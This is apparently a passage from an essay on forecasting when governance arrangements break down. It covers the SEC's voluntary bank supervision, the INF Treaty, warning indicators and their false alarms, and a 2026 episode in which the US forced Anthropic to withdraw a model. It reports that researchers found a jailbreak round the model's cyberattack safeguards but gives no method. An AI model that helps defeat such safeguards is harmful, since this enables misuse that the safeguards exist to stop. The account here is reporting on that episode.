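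On Sunday 15 August 1971, after a weekend at Camp David with a small group of advisers, President Nixon announced on television that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold. Governments agreed on new fixed exchange rates that December, but by March 1973 the major currencies were floating. Central banks' dollar reserves kept growing, from $81 billion at the end of 1972 to $197 billion five years later, even though the United States no longer promised gold for them. Triffin had identified the flaw more than a decade earlier and correctly explained how it would grow, but he did not foresee the date or what would follow.

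### Supervision that banks could leave

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began supervising large investment banks as whole companies. Until then it had regulated only their brokerage subsidiaries, because no law gave it power over the parent companies. To get the parents to agree to supervision, the SEC let their brokerages calculate how much capital they needed using their own risk models instead of its standard formula. The banks had another reason to agree, because the European Union was going to restrict foreign financial groups that had no group-wide supervisor. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns all joined.

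They may also have preferred the SEC because it was less demanding than the alternative. Fortune's *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* (2011) describes a study in which Federal Reserve staff interviewed nine firms in or before January 2008. Four had chosen the SEC, and the main reason firms gave for avoiding the Fed was how comprehensive its supervision was.

The SEC expected each parent company to hold capital worth at least 10 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' equity, so a 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its owners' stake. Because of the weighting, a bank with that little equity can meet the 10 percent standard with no other capital if the rules count each dollar of its assets as 30 cents on average. Each company also had to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive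 a year without unsecured loans. The SEC assumed that lenders would always lend against good collateral.

At the start of March 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns held $21 billion in liquid assets, four times what the SEC required. In the week of 10 March, lenders stopped lending to it even against good collateral. On Friday it needed emergency money from the Federal Reserve, and on Sunday another bank, JP Morgan, agreed to buy it. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that Bear Stearns had met the SEC's capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed, so a forecaster who relied on its compliance record would have had no warning.

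The audit also found that SEC staff had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. The bank's holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and exceeded its internal limits. Its risk managers were understaffed, at times lacked expertise in mortgages, and worked close enough to the traders to raise doubts about their independence. The staff discussed these risks but did little to make the bank reduce them. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks before finishing its inspections. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the auditors stressed that they had not tried to establish what caused the collapse, and the SEC division in charge called their report fundamentally flawed.

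Six months after Bear Stearns was sold, the programme lost its remaining banks. On 15 September 2008, Lehman Brothers announced its bankruptcy and Merrill Lynch announced its sale to Bank of America. Six days later, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which put them under the Fed's mandatory supervision.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the programme from the beginning. None of the five left before the crisis, so if Cox was right, the damage came from supervisors who were afraid to put pressure on the banks. The audit offers some support for this. Its outside expert, the economist Albert Kyle, found no sign that the staff had pressed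 Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. The staff behaved as though they had no mandate to press for more capital while the bank's ratio was above 10 percent.

Cox's predecessor, William Donaldson (2010), defended the programme in *Testimony of William H. Donaldson Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. He said that it had taken supervision as far as the law allowed, and that without it nobody would have overseen the parent companies. He added that banks and insurers under mandatory rules had failed too. The GAO describes one such case, the mortgage lender IndyMac. Its regulator had binding powers but rated it satisfactory from 2001 to 2007 despite concerns about its capital, assets and management. Firms' freedom to leave the programme probably made the SEC's staff more timid, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since regulators with full legal authority were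 also timid.

A simpler explanation became popular after the crash. ProPublica's *SEC Oversight of Investment Banks Was in Shambles* reported that in 2004 the SEC had exempted the banks from limits on their debt, and that their debt had then soared. The GAO found that neither the banks nor their brokerages had been under an explicit limit of this kind before or after the change. It also calculated the ratio of assets to equity at four of the banks:

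| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 31.9 |

All four ratios rose after 2003. But in 1998 three of the four were 28 or higher, and all four banks survived for another decade. Treating a ratio of 28 as a sign of imminent failure would have produced false alarms in 1998.

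Leonard Bole, an Indiana consultant who worked on risk-management software, warned the SEC in a January 2004 letter, listed in the SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule*, that the banks' models could not anticipate severe market turmoil. At the meeting that approved the programme, Commissioner Harvey Goldschmid said that if anything went wrong it would be an awfully big mess, then voted for it along with everyone else. GAO's *Financial Market Regulation* (2007) examined the programme a year before Bear Stearns failed, and mainly advised the SEC to measure performance better and work more closely with other agencies. Cox pointed out in a May 2008 speech published by the SEC that no law required such supervision, but Bear Stearns had already collapsed by then.

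### A missile treaty with an exit clause

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each side had visited the other's bases to confirm this.

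Several weaknesses were visible in the treaty's text. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The right to inspect expired in 2001. The two countries had a commission for discussing complaints, but no judge to settle them. The treaty also bound no country outside the former Soviet Union except the United States, so others were free to build the banned missiles, and China built a great many.

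Vladimir Putin complained about this last point in 2007 and warned that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless other countries joined. That autumn Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to join, without success. In July 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles of the banned type. Obama kept the United States in the treaty and tried to persuade Russia to comply. By early 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile.

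John Bolton, who had argued in 2011 for leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, became President Trump's national security adviser in April 2018. In October Trump announced that the United States would withdraw. In December the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to comply, and on 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was giving six months' notice. The treaty ended on 2 August. Within three weeks the US military had tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

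If the United States was right that Russia had been violating the INF Treaty, the treaty stopped constraining Russia years before it stopped constraining the United States, even though its text stayed the same. The 2019 date marks only the treaty's formal end. That end became much easier to foresee in February 2019, when the formal notice of withdrawal set a date for it. Companies' voluntary AI pledges usually don't require notice before withdrawal.

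Earlier forecasts would have been much harder. Someone who predicted after the public accusation in July 2014 that the treaty would end within a year, and repeated the prediction every July, would have been wrong five times before being right. An easy exit also doesn't reliably indicate a weak treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave on three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal since 1970.

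No new treaty replaced the INF Treaty. Russia promised not to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned unless the United States did so first, then dropped the promise in August 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The date had been public for five years, because the treaty's text allowed only one extension of up to five years and the two governments had used it in 2021. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The state of relations between the two governments would have been enough to make an analyst doubt that they would negotiate another treaty in time.

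### Missing a warning and ignoring one

When an arrangement fails, the people in charge may have missed the danger, or they may have seen it and done nothing effective. Better forecasting would help only in the first case. Telling the two cases apart requires a dated document that describes the weakness, evidence of who read it, and some idea of what those readers could have done.

SEC officials told the GAO that neither they nor other regulators had anticipated that lenders would refuse good collateral. But Bear Stearns, which the SEC supervised, had planned since November 2006 for a 60-day crisis in which it could not count on secured loans, and had tried to get lenders to commit in advance. The SEC's programme still assumed a year-long crisis in which such loans would always be available. SEC staff could have found this flaw in their rules by asking why the bank was preparing to lose access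 to secured loans.

The staff knew about the mortgage holdings, so the failure there was a failure to act. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, similarly concluded in 2011 that the crisis as a whole had been avoidable and that people had ignored the warnings. However, its members already knew the outcome, which exposed them to hindsight bias. Even acting on a warning may not be enough. Bear Stearns foresaw the danger and prepared for it for over a year, but it also came to rely more heavily on secured borrowing, the kind that disappeared in March 2008.

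Officials understood the warning about the dollar and delayed the breakdown. Triffin thought their measures had postponed it for much longer than he had expected. If so, his warning may have helped make his own forecast look premature. Scoring the forecast as a false alarm in 1965 would have been fair by the usual rules, but it would have ignored how hard policymakers were working to prevent the breakdown.

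An official can also have good reason to leave a known weakness alone. The gold link lasted about eleven years after Triffin's book. Suppose an official in 1961 had known that the link had a 9 percent chance of ending in any given year. The chance of a collapse during a four-year term would have been 31 percent, so an official who did nothing would have had a better than two-in-three chance of leaving office before one happened. A serious reform would have taken years of negotiation and done immediate political damage.

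Many officials could not have fixed these weaknesses alone. The SEC needed a law from Congress to make supervision mandatory. Replacing the dollar as the main reserve currency required the agreement of most major governments, and extending the INF Treaty to China required China's agreement. So when insiders leave a flaw alone, that is poor evidence that they consider it harmless. A forecaster who finds a serious flaw should ask who could fix it and whether they would have to give up something they value. If the fix depends on a party that benefits from the flaw, the arrangement will probably stay fragile however many people know about it.

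What follows a breakdown also depends on which institutions already exist. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, compared the responses to the 2008 crisis, a global cyberattack in 2017 and COVID-19, and argued that crises tend to empower existing institutions and seldom create new ones. The Federal Reserve already supervised bank holding companies, so it could take over supervision of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley within a week of Lehman's bankruptcy, and stricter banking laws followed. When the INF Treaty ended, no other body had authority over the missiles. Chatham House recommends investing in AI safety institutes and agreeing on emergency procedures before an AI crisis. Its three cases are too few to establish a rule, but forecasters judging whether control will become stricter or looser after a breakdown can check whether an organisation already has the staff and legal powers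 to take over.

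## Warning indicators and their false alarms

Bank leverage would have given a false alarm in 1998. Researchers have since tested better indicators on hundreds or thousands of cases, including cases that did not break down, but most alarms are still false when the event is rare.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that 2 percent of governance arrangements break down in a year. An indicator flags 80 percent of those that are about to break down, but it also flags 20 percent of those that are not. Out of 1,000 arrangements:

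| | Break down | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 784 | 788 |

Only 16 of the 212 flagged arrangements, or about 7.5 percent, break down. In general, the chance that a flagged arrangement will break down is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate of breakdown, h is the share of breakdowns that the indicator flags, and f is the share of survivors that it flags. For half of the flagged arrangements in this example to break down, f would have to fall from 20 percent to about 1.6 percent.

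The flag is still useful, because a flagged arrangement is about 15 times as likely to break down as an unflagged one. Whether to act on it depends on the cost of preparing. If a company can avoid a $20 million loss by spending $1 million on preparations, it should prepare whenever an arrangement is flagged, because doing so avoids an average loss of $1.5 million per flag. If the preparations cost $2 million, they would not be worthwhile.

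A second indicator can help reduce false alarms. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds of a breakdown by four, from 1 to 49 up to 4 to 49. If a second indicator is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, flags from both raise the odds to 16 to 49, a probability of about 25 percent. However, only 64 percent of breakdowns will get both flags. Political warning signs are also rarely independent. One damaging newspaper story can increase both public criticism of a rule and experts' worries about it, and an analyst who treats these as separate warnings counts the story twice.

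Accuracy figures can mislead, just as raw Brier scores can. The indicator in the example classifies 80 percent of arrangements correctly, but a forecaster who never predicts a breakdown is right 98 percent of the time.

### Political instability

A real forecasting model gave almost exactly the same result as this example. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) described work for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. They tried to predict, two years ahead, which stable countries would have a civil war, the failure of a democracy, state collapse or mass killing by the government. They counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than half a million people. An episode began in 1.9 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year). They did not count peaceful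 transitions to democracy, so the model leaves out several of the changes of 1989.

With so few events, they borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study heart attacks. They matched each of the 117 episodes that had usable data with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time, then compared conditions two years before the episode began. They tried a large number of variables and kept four:

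- the type of political regime, in five categories
- infant mortality compared with the world average
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries
- severe state discrimination against a minority

Regime type mattered most. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where leaders win office in competitive elections but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of an otherwise similar full autocracy. Income, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports, which other scholars had stressed, added nothing significant once the model included the four variables. More elaborate statistical methods did not do substantially better.

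In the matched sample, 87 percent of the country-years in the riskiest tenth had an episode two years later. That figure is high partly because the researchers built the sample so that episodes made up a quarter of it. In a more realistic test, they imagined an analyst who used the model every year from 1995 to 2004, updated it only with data already available, and flagged the fifth of countries at greatest risk. The analyst would have flagged 251 country-years, with 18 correct flags and 233 false alarms, and missed three episodes. So 7.2 percent of the flags would have been right, compared with a base rate of 1.7 percent. Even in the riskiest tenth, the figure was only about 11 percent.

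Many of these false alarms were probably just early. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half the countries entering the riskiest tenth would become unstable within five years. The model also lost little accuracy with data from four years before an episode of instability instead of two. Regimes and infant mortality usually change slowly, so a fragile country can stay flagged for years. The model is good at finding fragile countries but poor at predicting when they will break down.

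The test was a little easier than real forecasting, because the researchers had chosen the four variables after studying data that ran to 2003. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline; they struck autocracies, and the model rates full autocracies among the safest regimes. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and in one of armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change. If so, an indicator can pass a fair test and be out of date a few years later.

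### Banking crises

Ben Bernanke, Tim Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the US response to the 2008 financial crisis, all came to regard such crises as largely unpredictable. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) disagreed. Their paper, *Predictable Financial Crises*, covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A banking crisis began in about 4 percent of the country-years they studied.

Rapid borrowing was a weak predictor by itself. When three-year growth in private debt was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a crisis within the next three years rose by only 5 percentage points. Greenwood and colleagues predicted crises much better by combining debt with asset prices. Their business alarm goes off when, over the past three years, business debt has grown faster relative to the economy than in 80 percent of all country-years, and share prices have grown faster than in two thirds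 of them. The household alarm uses household debt and house prices in the same way. When debt and prices climb together, it is probably because lenders have become too generous.

They also tried a looser version, which requires debt growth only in the top 40 percent and price growth only in the top two thirds. The results show what a forecaster gains and loses by changing the settings:

| Alarm | Alarms followed by a crisis within three years | Crises preceded by an alarm |
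|---|---|---|
| Business and household together | 15 of 19 (79%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
| Business | 34 of 75 (45%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Household | 42 of 114 (37%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Either one | 61 of 170 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Business, looser version | 71 of 309 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Either one, looser version | 103 of 515 (20%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |

A regulator who wants four in five alarms to be right will miss most crises, and catching four in five crises means that four in five alarms will be false. Greenwood and colleagues argue that never acting on the alarms makes sense only if false alarms do far more harm than missed crises, perhaps implausibly more.

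The business alarm was right 45 percent of the time, against 7 percent for the political model. Most of this difference arises because banking crises are more common and because Greenwood and colleagues gave each alarm three years to prove correct, while Goldstone and colleagues allowed one. Both indicators raised the probability of the event they predicted about fourfold. At a yearly rate of 4 percent, the chance of a banking crisis in any three years is roughly 12 percent, which the business alarm raised to 45 percent. The political model raised the probability from 1.7 to 7.2 percent.

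The count of 34 correct alarms also overstates the evidence, because alarms come in streaks. Denmark set off the business alarm in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, which counts as three correct alarms for one crisis. The researchers also set the thresholds using data from the whole period, which no forecaster at the time could have done. However, thresholds based only on earlier data gave similar results, as did ending the study before 2008.

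A forecaster would still not have known when to expect trouble. The United States set off the household alarm in 2002, but its crisis did not arrive until 2007. Watching one country at a time would also not have been enough. Germany was nowhere near either alarm in 2007, but a third of the countries in the sample were in the business danger zone and slightly more were in the household one. Adding this global information raised Germany's estimated risk of a crisis within three years to 37 percent, and the crisis came the next year. Country-by-country forecasts in the Arab world failed because of the same problem of contagion.

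### Slow recovery as a warning

Both of these research programmes needed long lists of past failures to discover which conditions mattered. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and nine colleagues argued in *Nature* that very different systems might show the same warning signs near a tipping point, where a small push can cause a large and lasting change. An observer could then detect the danger without compiling such a list or fully understanding the cause.

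The main symptom of an approaching tipping point is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A ball nudged in a deep bowl rolls straight back to the bottom. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, though it still rests in the same place and looks just as settled. At the tipping point, nothing pulls it back. A political equivalent might be a currency that takes longer after each disturbance to return to its official rate.

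The mathematics is short. Let x(t) be how far the system is from its normal level in period t, and let φ, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. Then

x(t + 1) = φ · x(t) + a new random shock.

If the shocks have variance σ², then in the long run:

- Autocorrelation (the correlation between one period and the next) = φ
- Variance = σ² / (1 − φ²)

When φ is 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to less than a tenth of its size in 4 periods, and the variance is 1.3σ². When φ is 0.9, that takes 22 periods and the variance is 5.3σ². So as a system approaches its tipping point, each period should look more like the one before, and the swings should get wider even if the shocks stay the same size. To estimate φ from data, analysts remove the long-term trend and calculate

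r = Σ(x(t) − m)(x(t + 1) − m) / Σ(x(t) − m)²

where m is the average. They do this for a stretch of, say, two years, then move the stretch forward and see whether r is rising.

Scheffer and colleagues had some good evidence that slowing down can warn of a tipping point. Experimenters had seen it in lasers and neurons as they pushed these towards a known tipping point. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) examined eight abrupt shifts in the Earth's ancient climate and found rising autocorrelation before all of them. But Scheffer and colleagues also cautioned that a rare, violent shock can tip a system without warning even when it is nowhere near its tipping point, and that the signal, when it does appear, does not show when the system will tip.

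#### Cases chosen because they collapsed

Eight out of eight is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers picked those periods knowing that the climate had shifted. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, tested the effect of this kind of selection by simulating systems that were not approaching a tipping point but occasionally collapsed by chance. Among the systems that collapsed, the usual warning statistics gave an elevated rate of false positives. This makes sense because a system that collapses by chance has usually just had a run of random shocks in the same direction, and the resulting run of similar values looks like slow recovery.

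The title refers to the prosecutor's fallacy, a courtroom error. A prosecutor may show that the evidence would be very unlikely if the defendant were innocent, and wrongly conclude that the defendant's innocence is equally unlikely. Here the error is to observe that most systems that collapsed had shown the signal, and conclude that most systems that show the signal will collapse. Geddes made a related objection to Skocpol's theory of revolution.

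Systems can collapse without showing warning signals, and can show the signals without collapsing. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built fairly simple ecological models in which the most common signals do not appear before a collapse. An observer would need to know the system's mathematics in detail to predict whether a signal would appear, and people often gain that knowledge only after the collapse. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, reviewed research on both kinds of exception. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) adds that reliable detection can be hard even in the best case, when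 the system is approaching the kind of tipping point that the theory describes.

Tests outside the laboratory have been discouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) found the signals of limited use even in lakes, which were one of the field's favourite examples. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a similar failure for collapsing honey bee colonies. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating the signals as reasons to investigate further, not as definitive predictions.

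#### Stock market crashes

Financial markets have the best data of any human institution for this method. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues applied it to daily prices in three American and two European stock indices in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016). In the Dow Jones index, variance rose strongly before all four crashes they studied (1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008), but autocorrelation showed weak trends or none.

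The formula for variance shows two ways it can grow: φ can rise, meaning the system recovers more slowly, or σ² can rise, meaning the shocks get bigger. Since autocorrelation barely changed, Guttal and colleagues concluded that bigger shocks were the likelier cause, and that the markets may have been far from any tipping point when they crashed. If they are right, a forecaster can learn more from rising variance about the shocks than about the market's fragility.

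Rising variance might still be a useful alarm. A search of 115 years of the Dow for every strong upward trend in variance found 16. Five came before the four great crashes, four came before lesser crises, and seven were false alarms. This count is generous because it treats a signal that began in December 1995 as a warning of the crash of March 2000, and it credits the American index with warning of an Israeli crisis in 1983. If a warning has to begin within a year of the event, seven of the 16 were right, and the crash of 2000 had no warning.

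Their data ended in September 2015, when variance was rising strongly in the NASDAQ and German indices. They wrote that a crisis might be coming if the rise continued for some months, but gave no probability. Neither market crashed on the scale of 2008 in the following year.

Other statistics may do better. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* reports that the spread of information flickers before sudden market shifts. But the more statistics researchers try on the same few famous crashes, the more likely one will fit by luck.

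### How often international organisations end

An indicator's alarms are hard to interpret without a base rate of breakdowns, and for most kinds of governance nobody has counted them. International organisations are an exception. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced the organisations governments have founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer exist.

If a third of a group of organisations end over 40 years, only about 1 percent end each year. At that base rate, an indicator that flags 80 percent of the organisations that break down in a given year and 20 percent of those that survive would be correct in only about 4 percent of its warnings.

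The count is also only a rough guide to breakdowns as defined here. It can include organisations that closed without breaking down, because they had finished their work or merged with another. It can also miss a breakdown when an organisation keeps its offices and annual meeting long after its members have stopped following its rules.

### Calm as a warning sign

Taleb and the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton took a less statistical approach in *The Calm Before the Storm*, a 2015 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They listed five signs that a country was fragile: centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, too little turnover in political leadership, and no record of surviving a big shock.

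The fifth sign, and the most surprising, is a peaceful history. Taleb and Treverton compared Syria, which looked stable before 2011, with Lebanon, which looked chaotic. Syria then fell into civil war, while Lebanon, which had already been through a long civil war, coped with the effects of Syria's. They argue that small disturbances expose weaknesses and give people practice in dealing with them, so a government that suppresses every disturbance makes a larger one more likely.

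Pepinsky's model of investors supports part of this, because surviving only good times reveals little about an arrangement's strength. But that doesn't mean the arrangement is weak. A forecaster who knows only that it has never faced a shock should keep their estimate close to the base rate of breakdown, and raise it only if there is some sign that the calm is artificial, such as censorship or a subsidy that is hiding losses.

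Taleb and Treverton gave no weights, cut-offs or dates, so nobody can score their list. Goldstone and colleagues tested rough equivalents of several of its signs as predictors of political instability, with poor results. Public debt and dependence on oil exports did not improve their forecasts. They found no effect of earlier instability on the risk of new instability, in either direction. Full autocracies, which are usually centralised and seldom change leaders, were among the safest regimes. Taleb and Treverton could fairly reply that a two-year forecast is the wrong test for a weakness that may take decades to show, and that the Arab autocracies also looked safe until 2011. Debt does better in the banking study, but the indicator there is rapid borrowing combined with rising prices, while the list refers to the amount owed.

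Someone using an unweighted list of indicators could have defended a forecast of either stability or collapse in Lebanon. The country's record of surviving shocks pointed to strength, but its enormous public debt pointed to weakness. Its banking system began to collapse in 2019, and the government defaulted on its debts in March 2020.

This approach also conflicts with the work on stock markets, because Taleb and Treverton treat long calm as a warning and Guttal and colleagues treat growing turbulence as one. An analyst who accepts both without further conditions will be alarmed whatever happens. The two are compatible if decades of calm indicate fragility and months of growing turbulence indicate that shocks have arrived, but then the analyst has to specify beforehand how long each period must last.

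### What an AI governance indicator would lack

Goldstone and colleagues studied 117 episodes of political instability, and Greenwood and colleagues studied 50 banking crises. If a researcher followed 60 comparable AI rules and commitments for three years and 2 percent broke down each year, there would be three or four breakdowns to study. Even if an indicator flagged three out of four, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. Collecting 50 breakdowns at this rate would take about 40 years, and the political instability model became outdated much faster than that.

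A researcher could get more cases by including every guideline, pledge and bill, but these are not much alike. A model built on them might mainly show that pledges fail more often than statutes, which most people in the field would have guessed. It would be less useful for predicting which pledge will fail.

Testing for critical slowing down requires a long series of measurements, though not a list of past breakdowns. Guttal and colleagues used stretches of 500 trading days, about two years. A researcher who measured compliance with an AI rule once a month would need more than 40 years to collect 500 observations. With 18 monthly observations and a true φ of 0.5, the margin of error would be about 0.4 in either direction, so the researcher could barely tell quick recovery from slow. The researcher would also need monthly compliance figures, and for a voluntary commitment the companies may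 hold the only records.

Outcomes are also harder to judge than in the stock market, where everyone agrees on the closing value of the Dow, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a safety pledge has lost its force. To avoid hindsight bias, researchers would also have to rate the warning signs every year and publish the ratings before they knew the outcomes.

Publishing a warning may change the outcome, much as a reliable pattern in prices disappears once traders discover it and bet on it. A regulator that sees its rule on a list of fragile arrangements may repair it, and the warning will then be recorded as a false alarm. Triffin's warning might have been recorded that way if the dollar's link to gold had held. Companies that follow the rule may instead see the list, conclude that the others are about to stop following it, and stop first.

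## Sudden changes in AI governance since 2025

AI governance has had too few breakdowns for statistical analysis, but researchers can examine its recent sudden changes one at a time. In June 2026 the US government, which had spent seventeen months removing controls on AI, forced a company to withdraw two of the world's most capable models within hours. By September the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. During 2025 and 2026 the EU and Colorado also moved to postpone or narrow their broad AI laws, Canada's AI bill failed to become law, and Congress twice declined to override state AI laws.

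### The June 2026 restrictions

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that the administration thought it too burdensome to make companies submit safety tests to the government. In May 2025, according to MeriTalk, Trump announced that he would also drop a Biden rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips. American AI companies had good reason to expect that they would keep deciding when to release a model and who could use it.

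Trump seemed to confirm this on 2 June 2026 with the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Companies could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. The order stated that nothing in this part authorized mandatory licensing.

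The White House wrote on social media that day that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", PBS reported. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico calling the change the industry's latest victory. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued that a voluntary scheme was the most a president could legally do without Congress.

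Ten days later the government overrode Anthropic's decision to release a model. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company let only selected organisations use it. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the latest version of Mythos, but has extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

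*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of the safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies had also contacted officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

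At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

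#### Two accounts of one Friday

The government blamed Anthropic's attitude. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had warned the company about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Several of Fox's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order.

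Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given no details of its concern in writing. It also said that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company had never refused to fix anything.

The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical question, though much of it comes through Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in two weeks of tests, every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. The officials' complaint about trust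 is harder to check but seems to have mattered more, since a government that trusted the company could have spent the weekend discussing the report before acting.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under its export regulations, it can also write to a single company to require a licence for products that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Officials count giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

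Mayer Brown found little precedent for using these powers in this way:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the power did not yet exist.
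- The military intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers, which had staff in Canada, sued to annul the letter.

Hogue-Spears may well have been right that no statute clearly let the government demand models for review, but that did not secure companies' freedom to release them. Anthropic obeyed the letter in under five hours, and a court would have needed far longer to decide whether the letter was lawful. A forecaster needed to know what officials could do for a few weeks before anybody stopped them.

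#### What people could have seen beforehand

News reports available in early June already showed that the arrangement was under strain. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. Officials had also abruptly reversed course on the executive order several times over a period of months, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. An early draft would have made the reviews mandatory.

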